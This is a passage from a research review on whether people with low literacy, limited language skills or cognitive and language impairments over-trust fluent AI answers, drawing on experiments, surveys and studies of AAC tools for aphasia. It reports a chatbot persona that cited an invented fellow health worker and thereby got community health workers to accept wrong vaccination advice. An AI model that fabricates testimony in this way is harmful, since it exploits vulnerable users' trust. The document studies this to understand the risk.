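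*Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities* (Medina, 2013) extends Fricker's analysis to how people interact in conversation. On this view, it might matter that the assistant answered at once without asking which tablet the woman took.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fricker proposes that hearers compensate speakers who lack the shared concepts they need by giving them more credibility. An assistant could likewise take a vague message such as "pharmacist said something??" more seriously than its wording suggests. But if it deferred to every such message, it would also accept mistaken objections.

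These accounts suggest mechanisms to test, but they contain no measurements of how often people give way to an assistant for these reasons.

### Reasons to expect less deference

If the dense-prose hypothesis is right, a polished answer with long sentences and rare words should seem less true to someone who struggles to read it.

This assumes that people blame the text for the difficulty. Oppenheimer's students did think less of an author who used needlessly long words, but someone who has always struggled with reading may blame themselves rather than the answer. Long words can also impress people. Bower and colleagues cite earlier research in which people successfully distinguished doctors' medical advice from laypeople's, taking longer words as a sign of expertise.

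If the dense-prose hypothesis is right, simplifying a wrong answer would make it more dangerous for weak readers, because they would find it easier to believe. An assistant that writes fluently in short, plain sentences would remove whatever protection difficult prose gave them.

The distrust hypothesis rests on much the same experiences as the rank hypothesis but predicts the opposite. Suppose a benefits office has wrongly turned someone down three times, each time in a flawlessly written letter. That person may have learned to obey such language or to suspect it. Experiments in which people learned to treat easy-to-process statements as false suggest that people can learn this suspicion, at least when errors are obvious.

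To test this, researchers would need to record what people do as well as how much they say they trust the source. They would also need to check whether users think an assistant sounds official. A chatty reply might not, and some people may even see the assistant as an ally against the benefits office.

### Is the effect the same for everyone?

The best test of whether fluency affects everyone alike varied fluency by repeating statements rather than polishing their wording. *Investigating the Robustness of the Illusory Truth Effect Across Individual Differences* (De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues, 2019) combined seven studies with 2,196 participants. People read trivia statements or news headlines, then later judged the truth of a mixture of these and new ones.

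The researchers subtracted each person's average rating of the new items from their average rating of the repeated ones, then checked whether the difference was related to cognitive ability or thinking style. Someone who calls everything true has a high baseline but a difference of zero, so this design tests whether these traits change the effect of repetition.

Three of the studies measured ability. One gave 207 students a timed reasoning test, and the other two gave 399 online workers in total a vocabulary test in which they matched 50 words to four pictures. The vocabulary test comes closest to measuring articulacy, though matching a word to a picture is easier than finding the words for an objection.

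Ability did not predict the size of the repetition effect. The pooled data were about 21 times more likely if there was no relationship than if there was one. The data for intuitive and analytic thinking were also more likely if there was no relationship, by factors of about 7 to 21.

De keersmaecker and colleagues suggest that two opposing influences might be cancelling out. People with more ability may remember a statement better, which makes it easier to process the second time, but they may also rely less on that ease. If so, the result might not carry over to polished writing. A user reading an answer for the first time has nothing to remember, so only the second influence would remain. People with less ability might then respond more to polish, though nobody has tested this.

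*Truthiness, the illusory truth effect, and the role of need for cognition* (2020) found some evidence that people who enjoy effortful thought are more susceptible to repetition when nobody warns them about false statements. We would expect the opposite if the effect of repetition came from a reluctance to think.

Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, argue that such conflicts may arise because many experiments measure each person's effect too imprecisely. Their model separates baseline from response in the same way as the example at the start of this section:

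$$Y=\alpha_i+x\,\theta_i+\text{noise}$$

Here $Y$ is one truth rating by person $i$, $\alpha_i$ is that person's average rating, and $\theta_i$ is the effect of repetition on that person. The value of $x$ is 0.5 for a repeated statement and −0.5 for a new one. The reliability $\rho$ of the measured effect, where 1 means no measurement error, is

$$\rho=\frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2+2/L}$$

where $L$ is the number of statements of each kind. The ratio $\gamma$ compares how much the true effect varies between people with how much one person's ratings vary by chance. Its median in the datasets they analysed was 0.41.

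In the three studies of ability, each person judged ten repeated and ten new statements. With the median $\gamma$, the reliability of the measured repetition effect would be about 0.46. A true correlation of 0.30 between ability and the repetition effect would then appear as about 0.20, even if the ability test were perfectly reliable. These figures are rough, because Zajdler and Schnuerch analysed graded ratings, while the ability studies used true-or-false judgments. A larger sample would make the estimated correlation more precise, but it would still be too low.

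Raising the reliability to 0.75 would take about 36 statements of each kind. If polish behaved like repetition, each participant would need to judge 72 answers, which is a lot to ask of someone who reads slowly. Comparing group averages would be easier, because random errors in individual scores tend to cancel out. Researchers could give a few clumsy and a few polished answers to several hundred adults with low literacy and several hundred strong readers, then compare the average effect of polish in each group.

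## Do people with low literacy or a limited command of the language defer more?

People with low literacy or a limited command of the language may defer more, but few studies have tested this. The clearest result comes from a machine translation experiment in which misleading translations fooled people with little or no Spanish but not fluent Spanish speakers. Most other studies either did not measure literacy or asked people what they thought of AI without giving them wrong answers to accept or reject.

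Four things are easy to confuse here. *Reading literacy* is the ability to understand written text. *Health literacy* is the ability to find, understand, judge and use health information, which also takes some skill with numbers. *Schooling* is how long someone spent in education, which is only a rough guide to either kind of literacy. *Second-language skill* is specific to each language.

People's ratings of their own literacy or language skills may be less reliable than test scores, since people may not notice what they have misread. Denecke and Gabarron's null result for health literacy, for example, is based on a self-rating.

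### Translations that people can't check

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find something she had lost. They read four of her messages in Spanish, each with an English translation, and chose which of two photographs showed the place she meant. After each choice they learned whether they were right.

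The second and third translations contained errors. Some visitors got clumsy English that still pointed to the right photograph, such as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase" for a message about a string instrument. Others got a wrong meaning that didn't affect the choice, and the rest got one that pointed to the wrong photograph. In one misleading case, the woman had stepped on letters and signs from many languages, which matched a decorated floor near a lift. The translation used "write" instead, which matched a wall of sticky notes.

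Visitors who reported no Spanish or some Spanish chose correctly less often when the translation was misleading. Those who reported high proficiency did about equally well with every kind of error. The type of error had no significant effect on how confident people were in their choices.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who knew little Spanish often relied on the translations because they couldn't assess them, not because they assumed the translations were correct. Their baseline deference was high even though they didn't strongly believe what they read. Relying on the translations was also fairly sensible, since even a doubtful translation is a better basis for choosing between two photographs than a guess.

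The visitors faced a different difficulty from most people who use an assistant in a second language. About 90% reported high proficiency in English, so they could read the translation, though not the original. Someone with limited English who asks an assistant about tablets may struggle to read the answer itself. Only 46 visitors reported weaker English, and the researchers controlled for English proficiency rather than studying these people separately.

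*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) showed bilingual participants 30 answers in English and 30 in German, French or Japanese. Participants relied on confidently worded answers 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese, a difference that might come from what confident phrases convey in each language. The experiment can't show whether people with a poor grasp of the language defer more, because it excluded anyone who rated their own proficiency below C1, an advanced level.

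### Community health workers in India

Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs) are women who advise households in rural India on pregnancy, vaccination and childhood illness. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) tested how 61 ASHAs in Rajasthan responded to right and wrong advice from a chatbot.

The participants were trained workers with an average of almost 15 years in the job, not a low-literacy sample. About 13% had no more than a middle-school education, 69% had between a middle-school and a high-school education, and 18% had a degree. The researchers recorded schooling but did not test reading. They read the instructions aloud because literacy varied.

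Each ASHA looked at four mock WhatsApp exchanges in Hindi and said whether she would follow the chatbot's advice. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Two of the four questions had a clear answer in official guidelines, such as when to give a baby the BCG vaccine. The other two were harder in practice, such as what to do when a woman wants to give birth in a health facility but her family objects.

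The answers came from chatbots with four personas. One gave the information plainly, one cited what most local ASHAs did, one told a story about a fellow ASHA, and one quoted the health department. In clear cases, the ASHAs followed 84.7% of right answers and 58.7% of wrong ones overall, but the persona made a large difference.

| Persona | Right answers followed, clear cases | Wrong answers followed, clear cases | Wrong answers followed, harder cases |
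|---|---|---|---|
| Plain information | 81.8% | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| What most local ASHAs do | 86.7% | 57.1% | 80.0% |
| A fellow ASHA's story | 75.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| Health department | 90.5% | 9.1% | 7.1% |

These percentages come from small numbers. In clear cases, 90.0% is 18 of 20 wrong answers and 9.1% is 1 of 11. Another sample could easily give different exact figures, though a gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

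The ASHAs probably didn't say yes out of *acquiescence*, the tendency to say yes to a question whatever its content, because they rejected nearly all of the health department's wrong answers.

Interviews suggest why the two personas had such different effects. One ASHA already knew the right answer to a question, and she noticed the chatbot's mistake because its official style made her slow down and compare its answer with what she knew. The chatbot wrongly told another ASHA that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this, but she agreed because the chatbot said that an ASHA at her own health centre had advised the same, and she thought it might be a new rule.

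Her reasoning would have been sound if a colleague had really said so. Wadhwa and colleagues describe ASHAs' trust in their peers as a habit that usually serves them well. But the colleague's advice was invented, so the friendly persona added false information as well as a warmer tone. The 90% figure is therefore better evidence of the effect of made-up testimony than of friendly or fluent wording.

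The results also bear on the hypothesis that people often failed by officials will distrust official-sounding advice. The ASHAs liked the health department persona least. It won 11 of its 61 comparisons with other personas, while the fellow ASHA persona won 53, and one woman described a supervisor who had humiliated her in front of colleagues over a typing error. Yet they followed the health department persona's correct answers at least as often as the other personas'. The official style seems to have helped them tell correct advice from incorrect advice, which they could do because they had learned the guidelines. A parent who has never seen a vaccination schedule would have nothing to compare the advice with and might just follow it.

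Schooling, age and experience had no statistically significant effect on whether ASHAs followed the advice, though more educated ASHAs tended to follow fewer wrong answers. The least educated group had only about eight women, so the experiment could easily have missed a substantial effect of schooling.

### Older adults who argued with ChatGPT

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) compared 74 people in Japan aged 65 to 83 with 56 university students, and tested participants' abilities directly with a standard intelligence test.

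Participants read two moral dilemmas aloud. In one, they could save five people from a runaway trolley by switching it onto a track where it would kill one person. In the other, they could save the five by pushing a man off a footbridge. They rated on a six-point scale how appropriate it was to sacrifice the one person. They then read an argument from ChatGPT against their judgment and rated the sacrifice again.

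About 32% of participants switched sides on the first dilemma and 37% on the second. Older adults tended to switch more often than students, and on the first dilemma their ratings moved significantly further. On the footbridge dilemma, older adults with lower test scores were significantly more likely to switch to ChatGPT's side. People also switched more if they had been unsure of their first judgment or had found it difficult to make. General trust in AI did not predict switching, although it was the strongest predictor in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments.

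There are several reasons not to read this as overreliance among people with little education. The dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so switching sides isn't necessarily a mistake. No comparison group reconsidered the dilemmas without an opposing argument, and some people might have changed their minds anyway. Tamura and colleagues describe their tests as exploratory. The intelligence test covers memory, speed and reasoning as well as verbal skill, so low scorers did not necessarily have trouble with words. All the older adults had at least a secondary education, and 48 of the 74 had gone to college or university.

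If struggling to phrase an objection makes people doubt it, the link with initial doubt may matter more for less articulate users than the link with test scores. This is a guess, because Tamura and colleagues did not measure how easily participants could express themselves.

### Why attitudes are a poor substitute

Surveys reach far more people than experiments do, but they mostly measure attitudes. Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022), in *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, interviewed 32 people in India and surveyed 459, of whom 79.2% indicated they would accept decisions made by AI.

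Kapania and colleagues define *AI authority* as a legitimised power to influence people's actions without adequate evidence of the system's capabilities. This overlaps with unearned authority but is broader, since it can come from AI's general reputation rather than the wording of an answer. They found that four attitudes accompanied AI authority: faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude. Self-blame is especially relevant to people who find it hard to phrase questions, because a user who thinks "I must have asked it wrong" has no reason to trust the assistant less next time. The 79.2% figure describes acceptance of AI decisions in general and isn't a finding about people with low literacy.

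Sönmez (2026), in *Health literacy and attitudes toward clinical AI*, surveyed 354 adults in Istanbul and found that those with higher health literacy had more favourable attitudes to AI in medicine (a correlation of 0.51). The association remained after adjusting for age, gender and education. If attitudes measured deference, this would suggest that people with low health literacy defer less.

Attitudes toward AI don't measure how well people distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Two people could both strongly agree that medical AI is useful and trustworthy, but one might follow 95% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, while the other follows 95% of both. An attitude survey would give them the same score. The more skilled user might even like the assistant better, because they get the benefits and avoid most of the errors.

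The Istanbul survey is also limited as evidence about poor readers. Participants rated their own health literacy, and about 93% had some education beyond high school. People who tend to agree with statements could also score high on both questionnaires. That tendency can't easily explain the whole correlation, because a quarter of the attitude score came from questions about ethical concerns, which Sönmez scored in reverse.

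Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern for AI literacy. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, they gave 500 people a very short test of their knowledge of AI. Among those who saw only an ordinary disclaimer, people who understood language models less well trusted them more for health information and were more confident that they could tell when to rely on them. This doesn't contradict the Istanbul result, since someone can know a lot about health and little about AI. Neither study tested how well people could read.

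Some surveys cover checking rather than trust. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a survey by Alhur and Alnasser of 487 adults who had used generative AI for health information. Those with higher *e-health literacy*, or skill with online health information, reported a stronger intention to verify its advice. Those under a higher mental load reported less intention to check and a greater tendency to follow unverified advice. Long answers probably put more load on weak readers than on strong ones, which could plausibly raise weak readers' baseline deference. However, people who intend to check may not do so. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, self-rated knowledge of chatbots did not predict actual checking.

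### How hard are the answers to read?

Researchers usually estimate reading difficulty with formulas. One of the most common, the Flesch–Kincaid formula, gives a grade in the American school system:

$$\text{grade}=11.8\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}+0.39\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}-15.59$$

An assistant could give the woman with the blood-pressure tablets the right advice in two ways. "Swallow this tablet whole. If you cut it, too much of the drug comes out at once" has 17 words and 19 syllables in two sentences, which puts it at grade 0.9. "Dividing this formulation accelerates absorption of the active ingredient, so patients should swallow each tablet intact" has 16 words and 34 syllables in one sentence, which puts it at grade 15.7, roughly the end of a university degree. The formula measures only the length of words and sentences, so a false answer can get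 the same grade as a true one.

Kara, Ozduran and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the readability, quality, and reliability of responses*, applied this and six other measures to answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about ankylosing spondylitis, a chronic inflammatory disease of the spine. All three assistants wrote above the sixth-grade level that American medical bodies recommend for patients.

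*ChatGPT and low back pain* found that GPT-4's answers were even harder to read, mostly at college level. Only a prompt that asked for a fourth-grade reading level brought the typical answer down to an acceptable level (grade 5.8), and those answers were less accurate. Attempts to help weak readers with simpler language may therefore lose some accuracy. Both studies tested models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones may be easier or harder to read.

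Many adults would struggle with text at that level. In the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), about a quarter of adults aged 16 to 65 in the participating OECD countries scored at Level 1 or below in literacy. People at Level 1 can find clearly marked information in a short text, while those below it can at most understand short, simple sentences. The survey's levels don't correspond to school grades, so we can't use them to work out exactly how many people would fail to understand a given answer, but college-level prose about a disease is far beyond Level 1.

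Adults with low literacy or a limited command of the language rarely seem to take part in research on AI answers, even research meant to make medical writing easier to follow. *ReLay* (2026), a study of plain-language summaries written by AI, acknowledges that its participants may have been more health-literate than the general population. They most often reported that they rarely needed help with medical materials.

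### Checking an answer you half understand

A simple model shows why partial understanding makes some errors much harder to find than others. Suppose a reader has a 50% chance of understanding each sentence in a six-sentence reply, independently of the others. If one sentence contains a false statement, they have a 50% chance of understanding it and so being able to question it. To notice that two sentences contradict each other, they need to understand both, and the chance of that is 25%. To be sure that the reply never mentions slow-release tablets, they need to understand all six. The chance is

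$$0.5^6\approx 0.016$$

or under 2%. Real readers can guess at meaning from context, and sentences vary in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative. But they suggest that omissions will be especially hard for weak readers to find. They were already the hardest errors to find in Park and colleagues' general sample.

In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, the visitors who knew some Spanish noticed when a translation was clumsy, but not when it had the wrong meaning, which was the more important error. People who half understand an answer are in a similar position.

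A correct answer can also harm a reader who only partly understands it. Told "You can split this tablet unless it is a slow-release one", someone who understands only the first five words may split a slow-release tablet. Experiments on overreliance would miss this case because they count how often people accept wrong answers.

Such readers can still compare the main instruction with what they already know, as the woman could have done with the pharmacist's warning, or show the reply to someone else. But they can't easily tell from the reply itself whether it has left something out. Their only practical options may be to follow the whole answer or reject all of it.

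### Does wording influence these readers more?

So far, most of this evidence concerns baseline deference. Xiao and colleagues come closest to testing whether polished language affects people with weaker language skills more, because some of their translations were clumsy but harmless.

Visitors rated their willingness to use the translator again at 2.81 out of 5 after clumsy but harmless errors and 2.90 after misleading errors that sent them to the wrong photograph, a difference that chance could explain. Both ratings were slightly but significantly lower than the 3.00 they gave after errors that changed the meaning but did no harm. The low rating for clumsy errors is evidence that fluency affects trust beyond what accuracy justifies, but the effect did not vary significantly with how much Spanish people knew.

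When rating individual translations, visitors with some Spanish scored clumsy ones lower than correct ones, but visitors with no Spanish did not, even though the faults were visible in the English. Contrary to the surface-cue hypothesis, fluency mattered less on this measure to the people least able to check the content. However, only 63 visitors had no Spanish, so the experiment may have missed a modest effect among them.

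*Understanding continuance intention toward AI-driven healthcare services*, a survey of people's intentions, gives the surface-cue hypothesis slight support. Ease of use was more closely related to wanting to keep using a service among people with lower e-health literacy than among those with higher literacy. Information quality was more closely related to how useful people found the service among those with higher literacy. Both differences were small, and "ease of use" meant how easy the service was to operate, not how easy its text was to read.

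Written information can also have less influence on weaker readers. In the survey experiment *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, telling people what an AI device would add to their care raised acceptance by about 19 percentage points among those with high reading health literacy, but only 12 among those with low. This is consistent with people being less swayed by text they find hard to understand, but the experiment varied whether people got the information, not how well it was written.

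These studies, mainly Xiao and colleagues' experiment, provide some evidence that people who can't check an answer defer more at baseline. They don't establish that polished wording has a stronger effect on people with low literacy or a limited command of the language. The few relevant comparisons had mixed results, and none gave weak readers the same wrong answer in both clumsy and polished wording.

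## What is known about users with language or cognitive impairments?

Researchers know little about whether polished or confident wording makes people with language or cognitive impairments defer more to an assistant. Controlled tests are scarce. Most studies of these users and AI are small and measured opinions of a tool rather than how often users accepted its mistakes. Older research on interviews helps explain why some people say yes when they mean no, and part of it may apply to assistants.

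Language and cognitive impairments affect different abilities. In expressive aphasia, people struggle to produce language, but their understanding and judgement may be largely intact. For *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC*, Mao, Lee and colleagues (2025) worked with eleven people with aphasia, one of whom kept saying "I know, but I can't do it." (AAC, augmentative and alternative communication, covers anything from picture boards to apps that help people who find speech difficult.) But aphasia varies a great deal. Two of the eleven reported no difficulty with listening or reading, while another could understand only some phrases in either.

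Intellectual disability and dementia can make it harder for people to evaluate an answer as well as to respond to it. If the woman with the blood-pressure tablets had expressive aphasia, she might remember the pharmacist's warning but be unable to type it, and a button for objecting could help her. If she had dementia, she might not remember the warning at all, and the button probably wouldn't help.

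### Why people say yes to interviewers

In 1981, Sigelman and colleagues reported that people with intellectual disabilities often said yes to interviewers' questions regardless of the content. One sign of this *acquiescence* is agreeing with opposite statements, such as "I am usually happy" and "I am usually sad." *Questioning the answer* (Pilnick, Clegg and colleagues, 2010) describes how researchers came to treat acquiescence as a trait of people with intellectual disabilities.

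Finlay and Lyons challenged this view in a 2002 review, arguing that much of the yes-saying comes from hard questions and unequal power. Later work supports both points. According to *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement*, people with cognitive limitations have particular trouble with negatively phrased questions and questions about frequency, time or abstract ideas, and they are more likely to give biased answers as questions become more demanding. *Narrative Practice in Investigative Interviews of Individuals With Intellectual Disability* adds that adults with intellectual disabilities may feel compelled to give the answers authority figures seem to expect.

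Some apparent acquiescence may have another explanation. Pilnick and colleagues discuss an interview, recorded by Mark Rapley, in which a woman called Anne answered a survey question with "no". The form allowed only "never", "sometimes" or "usually", so the interviewer kept offering her those words. Anne stuck to her answer twice, then changed it on the third attempt. Rapley argues that she had already given a good answer and may then have worked out what kind of reply the interviewer needed, though someone who saw only the completed form might conclude that she was easily led.

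Pilnick and colleagues found a related problem in meetings about young people leaving special schools. When Stephen, a young man with a moderate intellectual disability, was invited to add anything he liked to the agenda, he paused and said he couldn't think of anything. His parents also declined, and his father explained that he hadn't known what the meeting would cover. An assistant that opens with an empty box and "How can I help?" may put users in much the same position.

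*Suggestibility* is a separate tendency to change one's account in response to other people's questions or reactions. Gudjonsson developed the standard test with police questioning in mind. *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate* explains its two main measures: "yield" is how often people accept false information in a leading question, and "shift" is how often they change their answers after being criticised. People who doubt their own memory and trust others are the most suggestible.

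### Does this apply to a chatbot?

The interview findings on acquiescence are about how people respond to questions, so they apply more directly when an assistant asks something than when it gives an answer, which is what it mostly does. If it asked the woman "These are ordinary tablets, right?", a yes would be weak evidence that they were. A yes to "Does that make sense?" after a long explanation would also be weak evidence that she had understood. The findings don't show that people with intellectual disabilities accept more wrong advice.

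Suggestibility might matter when a user does object. If she writes "pharmacist said no??" and the assistant confidently repeats its advice, that reply is similar to the critical feedback in Gudjonsson's test. A user who already doubts her memory might then drop the objection.

It is harder to say what happens to the imbalance of power when someone talks to a chatbot. A chatbot can't cut off someone's benefits or write a report about them, and it doesn't get impatient. One woman in Mao and colleagues' study found it very embarrassing to keep people waiting for an answer, but waiting is less of a problem when typing to a machine.

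But there is little reason to assume that acquiescence disappears without an interviewer. If it came mainly from having another person in the room, people should acquiesce less on the telephone. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode* describes studies of general samples in which one author found no difference between face-to-face, telephone and postal surveys, and two other teams found more acquiescence on the telephone than face to face. People who can't understand an interviewer's question also won't understand the same question from a chatbot.

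People with the most severe difficulties are often missing from this kind of research. In a survey of 11,391 adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, *Responsiveness to self-report interview questions by adults with intellectual and developmental disability* found that 62.1% answered the questions and, in the interviewers' judgment, understood them and responded consistently. Findings based only on such respondents may not hold for the other 37.9%.

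### Dementia and mild cognitive impairment

Rogers, McGeown and Moshfeghi (2026), in *Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia*, surveyed 286 older people in the UK. Ninety-two of the responses concerned people with early dementia or mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that is less severe than dementia. Carers gave five of these responses.

Only 40 of the 286 people used generative AI, including 13 in the impaired group. These 13 felt less able to use it independently, averaging 4.00 out of 5 compared with 4.68 for the other users. With so few people and several questions, this difference could easily be due to chance.

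The results for web search are more reliable because nearly everyone used it. People with impairments reported more trouble remembering what they were looking for (4.00 compared with 4.80 on a scale where higher is better), and they felt lost more often. Someone who loses track of their question may also fail to notice that a fluent reply has answered a different one, though the survey didn't test this.

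Ten of the participants also joined focus groups. An 82-year-old man with mild cognitive impairment said he could use chatbots only by thinking of them as people, and as "more intelligent and more verbal than I was". This is close to the idea that people who struggle with words take fluency as a sign of rank. But he also described quizzing a chatbot about events he had taken part in and noticing that its account was wrong. He was confused when it apologised. He said that if he had not been there, "I would have believed everything the machine told me". He seems to have deferred to the chatbot in general but trusted his own memory of events he knew at first hand.

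Other participants were wary. A man with Alzheimer's disease warned that people who can no longer tell fact from fiction could be misled or harmed, and mistrust was a common reason for not using AI at all. We therefore can't predict from a diagnosis whether someone will be too trusting or too suspicious. Most of these people had mild conditions and could complete an online survey, so we can learn little from the results about later stages of dementia.

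Memory may matter most over time. A man whose condition affected his planning and self-control said he would like training in AI but might not remember what he had learned. He might also forget an assistant's mistakes. People lose faith in a confident speaker after catching an error, but someone who forgets the error has no reason to be more careful next time.

### Using AI without trusting it

*I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven focus groups with 20 disabled people in the United States. Only two had an intellectual or developmental disability, two had a speech disability and one used AAC. The rest had other conditions, such as blindness, deafness or chronic illness, so the study is mainly about disability in general.

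Seventeen of the 20 participants used generative AI, often despite serious doubts about its accuracy, its use of their data or the companies behind it. One participant, Fran, generally didn't trust AI but described it as "a means to an end" in an inaccessible world. Another, Lex, started asking ChatGPT to make emails sound professional after a professor reacted angrily to one.

These people show why it is a mistake to infer trust from use. Someone may follow an assistant's answer because nobody else is available to help, in which case making the answer less polished would not change what they do. Trust and need can also be hard to tell apart. One woman said she "literally" trusted these tools, explaining that she needed them to read and even to talk to people. Johnson and colleagues interpret this as necessity rather than confidence, but she may well have meant both.

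Many participants checked what AI told them. One looked up the same question on Google, and another asked her doctor without mentioning that she had already asked a chatbot. Checking takes energy, though, and Lex pointed out that some people don't have enough to spare. Johnson and colleagues suggest that it is especially hard for people with memory problems or "brain fog", who may forget which answers they have already checked. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

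### When the assistant speaks for the user

Many people with aphasia or a speech impairment want AI to help them express themselves rather than give them information. They supply a few words, the assistant turns these into a full sentence, and they decide whether it says what they meant. The assistant is guessing at a meaning the user already knows. Even so, a user may accept a fluent sentence that is wrong, either because they don't notice the difference or because correcting it is too much work.

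Mao and colleagues built four tools for people with aphasia, using older OpenAI models, and tested them with eight people. One man said "I go to London for to eat, and it is awesome." The software transcribed "for to eat" as "for Eid" and produced a fluent summary about celebrating Eid in London. A woman who wanted to thank her friend Michelle for treating her to dinner wrote "Michelle thnk you the diner last niht" and got back a sentence thanking Michelle *at* the diner.

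The man called his summary "not good at all", so aphasia did not stop him from noticing that a well-formed sentence was false. But examples like these can't show how often people miss such errors. If a participant had unknowingly accepted a wrong sentence, the researchers might have recorded a satisfied user. The participants also had time to think, and researchers operated the software for them.

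One of the tools checked a word by drawing a picture of it and asking whether the picture was right. Answering "yes" ended the task, while "no" brought up three more words and pictures to review, so "yes" is the easier answer for someone who is tired. Another man with aphasia told Mao and colleagues that when people repeatedly failed to understand him, he would give up or agree with them, even if they got his meaning wrong.

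Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose a tool guesses a user's meaning correctly 70% of the time, and the user says yes to 95% of its right guesses and 10% of its wrong ones. After a yes, the chance that the guess was right is

$$\frac{0.70\times0.95}{0.70\times0.95+0.30\times0.10}\approx0.96$$

If the user is worn out and says yes to 60% of wrong guesses, the chance is only about 0.79. The user has approved the sentence in both cases, but in the second the approval adds little information to the tool's original estimate.

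Correcting a sentence can take a lot of effort even for people who have no trouble finding words. Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2025), in *I, Robot?*, report that AAC users typically compose 12 to 18 words a minute, while ordinary speech runs at 125 to 185. At 15 words a minute, retyping a ten-word sentence takes 40 seconds, and the conversation may have moved on by then. Accepting a suggestion can take a single tap. Accepting one that is slightly wrong may be sensible, and some AAC users in the team's earlier research were willing to give up some authorship for speed.

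Tobias Weinberg, the lead author, has a speech impairment and usually communicates by typing on his phone. He collected seven months of his own messages, trained a model on them with his colleagues, and used its suggestions for three months. The model reproduced much of his multicultural way of talking but left out part of his personality. He had avoided swearing and certain jokes because he knew the app was recording him, and he later removed other expressions he didn't want the model to use on its own. The model also sometimes brought up intimate details at the wrong moment.

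This is the experience of one person, Weinberg, who has no cognitive impairment and helped design the system. The team also did not measure how much effort reviewing the suggestions took. Still, if a model trained on someone's own messages can misrepresent him, an ordinary assistant working from only a few keywords probably will too.

Accepting an AI's suggested words may even change what people think. Weinberg and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which AI writing assistants whose suggestions favoured a particular opinion influenced both what people wrote and what they believed afterwards. The experiments concerned AI writing tools in general, so it is unclear whether AAC users would respond the same way.

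### An app for aphasic speech

*R-SPEAK, an AI-Based Smartphone App to Enhance Communication* (Al-Tamimi, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complete system for people with mild to moderate expressive aphasia. The planned app uses a language model to turn a person's speech into a clear sentence, then reads the sentence aloud once the person approves it. Four people with aphasia tried a prototype by answering eight questions about booking a holiday, and the researchers interviewed them and one carer.

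The four users gave the prototype an average usability score of 75 out of 100, where a score above 70 is considered acceptable. The score measures how easy the app was to use, not whether its sentences matched what users meant. The model sometimes misinterpreted them or produced too many words. Three of the four had some difficulty reading, which makes wordy sentences harder to check. A speech therapist who saw the prototype stressed that users must be able to monitor its output and cope with the mental effort this takes.

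It is hard to measure how accurately such an app conveys meaning. Al-Tamimi and colleagues chose their model by testing several on 30 recorded exchanges with people with aphasia. Team members judged which interpretations were best, but they couldn't ask the speakers what they had meant. A model could therefore score well by making the same wrong guess as the team.

In a later test of small models, the best one responded in 0.6 seconds on average, compared with 2.4 seconds for the prototype's model. Another language model rated it almost as highly (0.81 compared with 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1). Speed matters because silences of a second or more can disrupt a conversation, but the smallest models often added things the speaker hadn't said.

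### What people gain

The benefits can be considerable, because other people often ignore or misjudge halting speech. One woman in Mao and colleagues' study said people turned to her husband for answers, although she could speak if they waited. Another said strangers sometimes thought she was drunk. The carer in the R-SPEAK study said her 62-year-old husband wanted to order a meal without her help. A therapist thought the app could help nurses understand patients at weekends, when no speech therapist was on the ward.

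Several people who tried Mao and colleagues' tools were delighted with them. A man with severe aphasia used fragments about a statue of Mary, candles and praying to describe a visit to a university, and the software turned them into a short, orderly account. "I was messing up, but they helped me organize it," he said. Another man, who usually replied with single words, called a sentence made from his keywords "beautiful". Participants particularly liked a tool that offered three sentences to choose from and edit, and one said this left him with no worries about his autonomy.

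Even a mistake by the software could be useful. When one woman said "Sunday" and it drew an ice-cream sundae, she realised that people might misunderstand her in the same way.

The most detailed record of what an assistant can add comes from a single patient. In *Harnessing AI for aphasia*, Allen, Brennan and colleagues (2025) helped a 75-year-old man use ChatGPT to write his autobiography. His aphasia, from a stroke eight years earlier, affected his listening as well as his speech and writing. He lived alone, drove, and managed his own finances. In each of ten weekly sessions, he wrote for about 25 minutes without ChatGPT, sometimes with a clinician's help, then spent another 25 using ChatGPT to edit or expand his writing.

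| Measure | Without ChatGPT, first five sessions | Without ChatGPT, last five | With ChatGPT, first five | With ChatGPT, last five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 36 | 9 | 17 | 32 |
| Words per sentence | 10 | 13 | 35 | 22 |
| Errors | 54 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors per sentence | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Awkward phrases | 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Errors here are mistakes in meaning, grammar, pronouns and punctuation. The text he produced with ChatGPT was clearly cleaner, and by the end he was producing more of it. Without ChatGPT, his writing did not clearly become more accurate. He made fewer errors in total because he wrote far fewer sentences, but his error rate stayed at about 15 per 100 words.

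Allen and colleagues counted errors in the edited text but did not report checking whether it kept the participant's meaning. He did look at it critically, complaining in three of the ten sessions that ChatGPT sometimes wrote long, complicated sentences. He came to prefer the simple instruction "edit the following". He had substantial help from a clinician and had once worked as a software engineer, so other people with aphasia may find ChatGPT harder to use. A year later he still used it for song lyrics and pictures, with a clinician's help, but not to edit his emails.

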